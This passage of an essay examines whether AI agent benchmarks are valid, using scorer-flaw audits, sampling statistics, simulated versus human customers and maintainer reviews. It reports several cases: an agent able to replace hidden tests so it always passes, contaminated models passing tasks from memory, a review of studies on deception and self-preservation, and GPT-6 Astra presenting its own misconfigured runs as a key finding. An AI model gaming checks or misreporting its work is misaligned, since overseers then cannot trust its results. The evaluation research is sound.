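| The tasks represent the construct poorly | Construct a representative dataset; acknowledge the limits of reusing old ones | Sample items across the whole range of tasks; compare results with the original dataset |
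| Scores depend on something else | Measure only the phenomenon; prepare for contamination; analyse errors | Check the effect of a required answer format; keep some items secret |
| A difference between models may be chance | Use statistical methods to compare models | Report uncertainty for every main score |

As an example, Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems from 2021. Its designers defined the task well and wrote the questions from scratch, but they kept no items secret and did not analyse models' errors. Models later did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues still call GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths, and only doubt its use as evidence of logical reasoning.

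BetterBench gave GSM8K the third-lowest design score of the 24 benchmarks it assessed. That score is compatible with Bean and colleagues' verdict, because BetterBench gave points for what designers had done and documented, while Bean and colleagues asked whether the test supports a particular claim. A benchmark can evidently omit many good practices and still support a narrow claim.

### Sampling error on a small agent benchmark

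The statistical recommendation matters most for agents, because agent benchmarks can be so small. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks. Suppose an agent passes 46 of them, or about 70%. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of this score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 66) ≈ 0.056.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 11 points, so the agent's pass rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 81%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 900 tasks. The calculation also assumes random sampling. If the designers chose whatever tasks were convenient, the interval can't be used to estimate how the agent would do on the kinds they left out.

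Now suppose a second agent passes 38 tasks, or 58%. If the two agents had taken separate samples of tasks, the 12-point difference would have a margin of about 16 points, so it could easily be chance. But they took the same test. An unusually hard set of tasks would have lowered both scores, and much of that effect cancels out when we compare them. What matters is the tasks on which the agents differ. If only the first agent passes *b* tasks and only the second passes *c*, out of *n* in total, the standard error of the difference is

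√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

If the first agent passes nine tasks that the second fails, and the second passes one that the first fails, the margin is only about 9 points and the 12-point lead is probably real. Pairing helps less if the agents are good at different things. If the first agent passes 18 tasks that the second fails, and the second passes 10 that the first fails, the lead is still 12 points, but the margin is about 15.

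Nobody can do this calculation from a leaderboard that publishes only total scores, which is a practical argument for releasing item-level data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that developers and researchers publish the result for each item by default, along with the item itself, the test conditions and the model's response. Every evaluation already produces this data, but most evaluators throw it away after computing the average. To show that sharing it is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Similar data exists for some agents. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentBoard* table records how 13 models did on 867 tasks in nine interactive environments, with 95% of the results filled in.

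One objection is that publishing test items makes contamination more likely, but the proposal describes this risk as manageable. A benchmark could also keep its tasks secret and publish only which ones each agent passed, which is enough to compare two agents. Outsiders could not then check whether the tasks are good, so full release is still better where contamination is not a serious worry.

### From missing evidence to "largely useless"

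Like Berndt and colleagues' survey, both audits mostly record what designers reported, so they may have missed evidence of validity. Reuel and colleagues ignored information from third parties, and Bean and colleagues read the paper that introduced each benchmark. The audits could also credit a benchmark with validity it lacks, since a paper can give a sensible rationale for a benchmark whose scorer is broken. Finding such a fault usually requires inspecting the tasks or running the benchmark, as later auditors of agent benchmarks did.

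The Oxford-led review also stops at 2024, misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. Its percentages may therefore not hold for the agent benchmarks that companies report today. Still, Berndt and colleagues found missing definitions, which suggests that at least one of the problems persists.

Some people draw much stronger conclusions. On their website, Bean and colleagues write that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters", which their review did not test. Branford and Kraft (2026) go further in *The Benchmark Trap*. Citing the review, they argue that a systematic "lack of (evidence for) construct validity" makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That phrase combines the claim that nobody has shown that these benchmarks measure what they are supposed to with the claim that they don't. The review supports the first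 claim for many benchmarks, but Branford and Kraft soon drop the parenthetical and write as if they had established the second.

A benchmark can be valid even when evidence of its validity is missing, as GSM8K shows. Zhang and colleagues also found that different benchmarks rank models in much the same order once every model has had the same preparation, which would be hard to explain if most benchmarks were useless. But people who rely on a score need some reason to think it supports their conclusion, and the fact that nobody has proved it wrong is not much of a reason. An airline choosing a booking agent, for example, should treat an unvalidated score as weak evidence and run its own trial.

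Branford and Kraft have stronger evidence in particular cases. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, and the partnership stayed secret until the company was advertising its o3 model's score on it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the team behind Llama 4 had "fudged" its results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. That is a good reason to distrust the Llama 4 scores, but it is not evidence against the benchmarks themselves. Branford and Kraft's main argument is that benchmarks direct researchers' work towards goals set by rich companies and marginalise other work, which could be true even of perfectly valid benchmarks.

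*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) handles the distinction better. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard for its developers to predict or steer, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the findings would hold in real deployment), and settled disagreements by majority vote. They then recorded separately whether its findings pointed towards the property or away from it. A study rated "insufficient" on any of the three kinds of validity counted as speculative, whatever it had found.

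The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". No study had high external validity, and only one was rated strongly enough to support more than a "weak" judgment. That study found evidence against situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). Uuk and colleagues stress that their verdict describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is unlikely. The verdict is more cautious than one might expect, since three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the team chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

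The ratings involve a lot of judgment. The verdict on situational awareness was "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The studies cover only models released up to mid-2025. Better evidence on the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get responsibly. For example, a fully realistic test of autonomous replication would give an AI system a real chance to escape.

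## What a place on an agent leaderboard shows about deployment

Auditors of agent benchmarks have gone further than BetterBench and the Oxford-led review by running the tests, and other researchers have compared scores with results from real customers and real work. Their findings matter to a company that wants to deploy a leaderboard's top agent, because the company is relying on three inferences. The first is that the agent completed the tasks it was marked as passing, which requires outcome validity. The second is that completing those tasks shows the agent has the ability the designers wanted to test, which requires task validity. The third is that an agent with this ability will do well with the company's own customers or code, which requires predictive validity.

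### From a pass to a completed task

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist around outcome validity and task validity and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. When they identified a fault using the checklist, they ran experiments to measure how much it changed the scores. Seven benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

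The flaws varied widely in how much they could inflate scores. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues do not say that any ranked agent did this. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not the shape of the data, and it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. WebArena, where agents operate websites, overstated performance by at most 5.2 percentage points.

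Even a small scoring error can change a ranking. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the scorer runs tests that the agent has not seen. Zhu and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues, who found that agents could pass 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) without a correct fix. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong, presumably because the leading scores were close.

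Scorers also mark correct work as wrong. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. Websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points.

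Defenders of benchmarks can therefore fairly reply that benchmarks wrongly fail some attempts as well as wrongly passing others, so agents are not necessarily worse than their scores. But this reply does not justify inferring from a pass that the agent completed the task, because the pass may still be one of the wrong ones.

Even with an accurate scorer, "completed" can mean several things. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it through 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Two people then judged 120 of the conversations on three questions:

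- task: whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly;
- policy: whether the agent kept to the company's rules;
- commitment: whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone.

In results weighted to represent all the conversations, the benchmark's own scorer agreed with these human judgments 82% of the time on task, 76% on commitment and 65% on policy. Labelling every conversation compliant would have matched the policy judgments more often, at 69%. A pass is fairly good evidence that the agent handled the request correctly, but poor evidence that it followed the rules. Inconsistent human labels may explain some of the disagreement on policy, since the two judges, Im and a colleague from the same organisation, often disagreed about it even after meeting to align their criteria.

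A company with an agent in service has no answer key, so it may ask another language model to judge the conversations. Im's model judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scorer only 56.2% of the time, so it was reliable but may have been measuring the wrong thing. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The judge passed all 11, and a judge using a stronger model passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that flags any unexpected database change also caught all 11, but this was guaranteed because Im counted only conversations with such a change.

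Validating a leaderboard against live service is harder if a model judges the live conversations, because a high success rate there may only reflect a lenient judge.

### From completed tasks to the ability

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The scorer records a pass if the database stays unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks, for a score of 38%. It would have ranked above an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

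This is a failure of task validity if the task is to leave the booking alone, because the idle agent completed it without knowing any airline rules. If the task is to explain the refusal to the customer, the idle agent did not complete it and the scorer wrongly passed it, which is a failure of outcome validity.

The 38% is more like the score that guessing earns on a multiple-choice exam, and it would be a mistake to subtract it from every other agent's score. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the tasks that the idle agent passed, since passing them all would have given it at least 38%. It probably made forbidden changes on some of them, which is worth knowing. But these tasks can't distinguish a well-judged refusal from silence, and the average mixes them with tasks that require action. An airline would learn much more from separate scores for the two kinds of task, along with the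 score of an idle agent.

Contamination undermines the same inference, because an agent may complete a task from memory. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, a Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not specify. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1. Overly strict tests increase the effect of contamination, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass tests that it would fail if it solved the problem afresh.

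A simulated customer can also make a task too easy. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent can then pass without gathering information, which was part of what the task was meant to test. The proposed remedy is to score the simulated customer separately from the agent. That would help show whether the agent faced the intended task, but the score measures whether the customer follows its instructions, not whether it behaves like a person.

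### What designers have repaired or withdrawn

The checklist's findings date from 2025, and some of the benchmarks have changed since. Zhu and colleagues helped to fix CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. Its scorer had counted a database attack as successful whenever the command SLEEP appeared in a log, even if the database never ran the command. Correcting this and another fault reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, still contains many tasks in which the right response is to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop benchmark.

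SWE-bench has a less encouraging history. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix problems in the original benchmark, keeping 500 of the 1,699 tasks it had asked experts to review. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI may have had a competitive motive, because Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of the benchmark's history. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

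OpenAI then audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation to use the benchmark. Engineers judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

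Such repairs support the inference that an agent that passes has completed the task, and the further inference that it has the ability being tested, but only for the repaired version. They do not show that the score predicts anything in deployment. Buyers also need to know which version a leaderboard uses and whether anyone has checked it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had verified one benchmark and found three flawed in its latest reviews, while four others had too little published information for a verdict.

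### Two agents with the same average

Suppose that a benchmark has no such flaws and that two agents each average 80% on it. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task. Agent B always passes four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest. The chance of passing a randomly chosen task eight times running is

A: 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

B: 0.8 × 1⁸ + 0.2 × 0⁸ = 80%.

If an agent's average score is *m*, its chance of passing a task *k* times in a row is between *m*^*k*, when all tasks are equally hard for it, and *m*, when it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% of the time on eight in a row. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been only 2%, so it must have passed some tasks reliably and others much less often.

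Which agent is better depends on the job. An airline would probably prefer B if it could tell in advance which requests B fails on and send those to its staff. A software company that can reliably test each result might prefer A, because it can rerun A when a result fails. A would succeed at least once in three attempts 99.2% of the time, while B would keep failing on the same tasks.

An agent's success rate can also depend on the mix of requests. If half of the airline's requests were of the kind that B can't handle, B's success rate would fall to 50% and A's would stay at 80%. An average doesn't show which kinds of requests an agent fails on, which is another reason to publish results for each task, with repeated runs.

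### Simulated customers and real ones

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and varied the language model that played the customer. Across four customer models, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Comparing two agents is therefore unreliable if they faced different simulated customers.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, and with American participants it was 45.2%. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer,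 it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks would have occurred even with a perfect simulation, because an agent can fail a task five times out of five partly through bad luck and then do better on the next attempt. Three tasks per level is also a very small sample. The evidence for differences between groups of people is stronger. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and this gap remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. A company's results may therefore depend on who its customers are, and a test with one simulated customer can't measure that.

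Zhou and colleagues' larger test also found that most simulated customers inflate success rates. Both teams tested only one agent, so their results show that scores change when people replace the simulated customers, but not whether the ranking of agents changes too. It could well change, because Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tend to change course without complaint when the agent makes a mistake, whereas people push back. An agent that handles complaints well would therefore get little credit for it in a simulation.

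Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a way to combine such losses:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃,

where the three factors are the validity that remains after the choice of tasks, the simulation of users and the judging of results. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% is left. Caban calls this a heuristic and not a theorem, and could not find a value of *V*₃ for any of the five benchmark configurations in the analysis. The formula is a useful reminder that small faults add up, but it treats every fault as a loss, whereas wrong passes and wrong failures can partly cancel in an average.

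### Scores and real work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares benchmark scores with deployment more directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

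The reasons for rejection affect different inferences from a benchmark score. Some patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, so passing the benchmark did not show that the agent had completed the task. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The agent had done what the benchmark asked, but its score did not predict whether the project would use the patch. METR does not treat these results as a fixed limit on what agents can do, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting could probably solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap between passing the benchmark and being accepted may be different today.

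One response is to score agents by the maintainers' own criteria, as FrontierCode does. This mainly gives better evidence that an agent that passes has completed the task. It also makes the test more like deployment in projects with similar standards, though someone still has to check that agents with higher scores do more useful work.

Epoch AI tried that kind of check on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and all of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it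 was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

These results show that a top rank does not mean an agent can do a job unaided. Agents are still of some use at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the overall results look worse.

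A flawed ranking can still help a buyer who only wants to know which agent to try first. METR says its findings are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. If a fault affects all agents about equally, their order stays the same, much as the order of image classifiers did when the dataset changed. This argument supports comparing agents, but it doesn't show that each pass is correct or that the score will match the success rate in deployment.

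METR's data are a reason for caution when scores are close. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would accept hardly any more of its patches. GPT-5 passed 61, yet its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

The ranking also has to cover the kind of work the agent will be deployed to do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on Epoch AI's overall index and its software engineering index. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that wanted a coding agent and looked only at the overall ranking would have started with the model that scored lower on the more relevant index.
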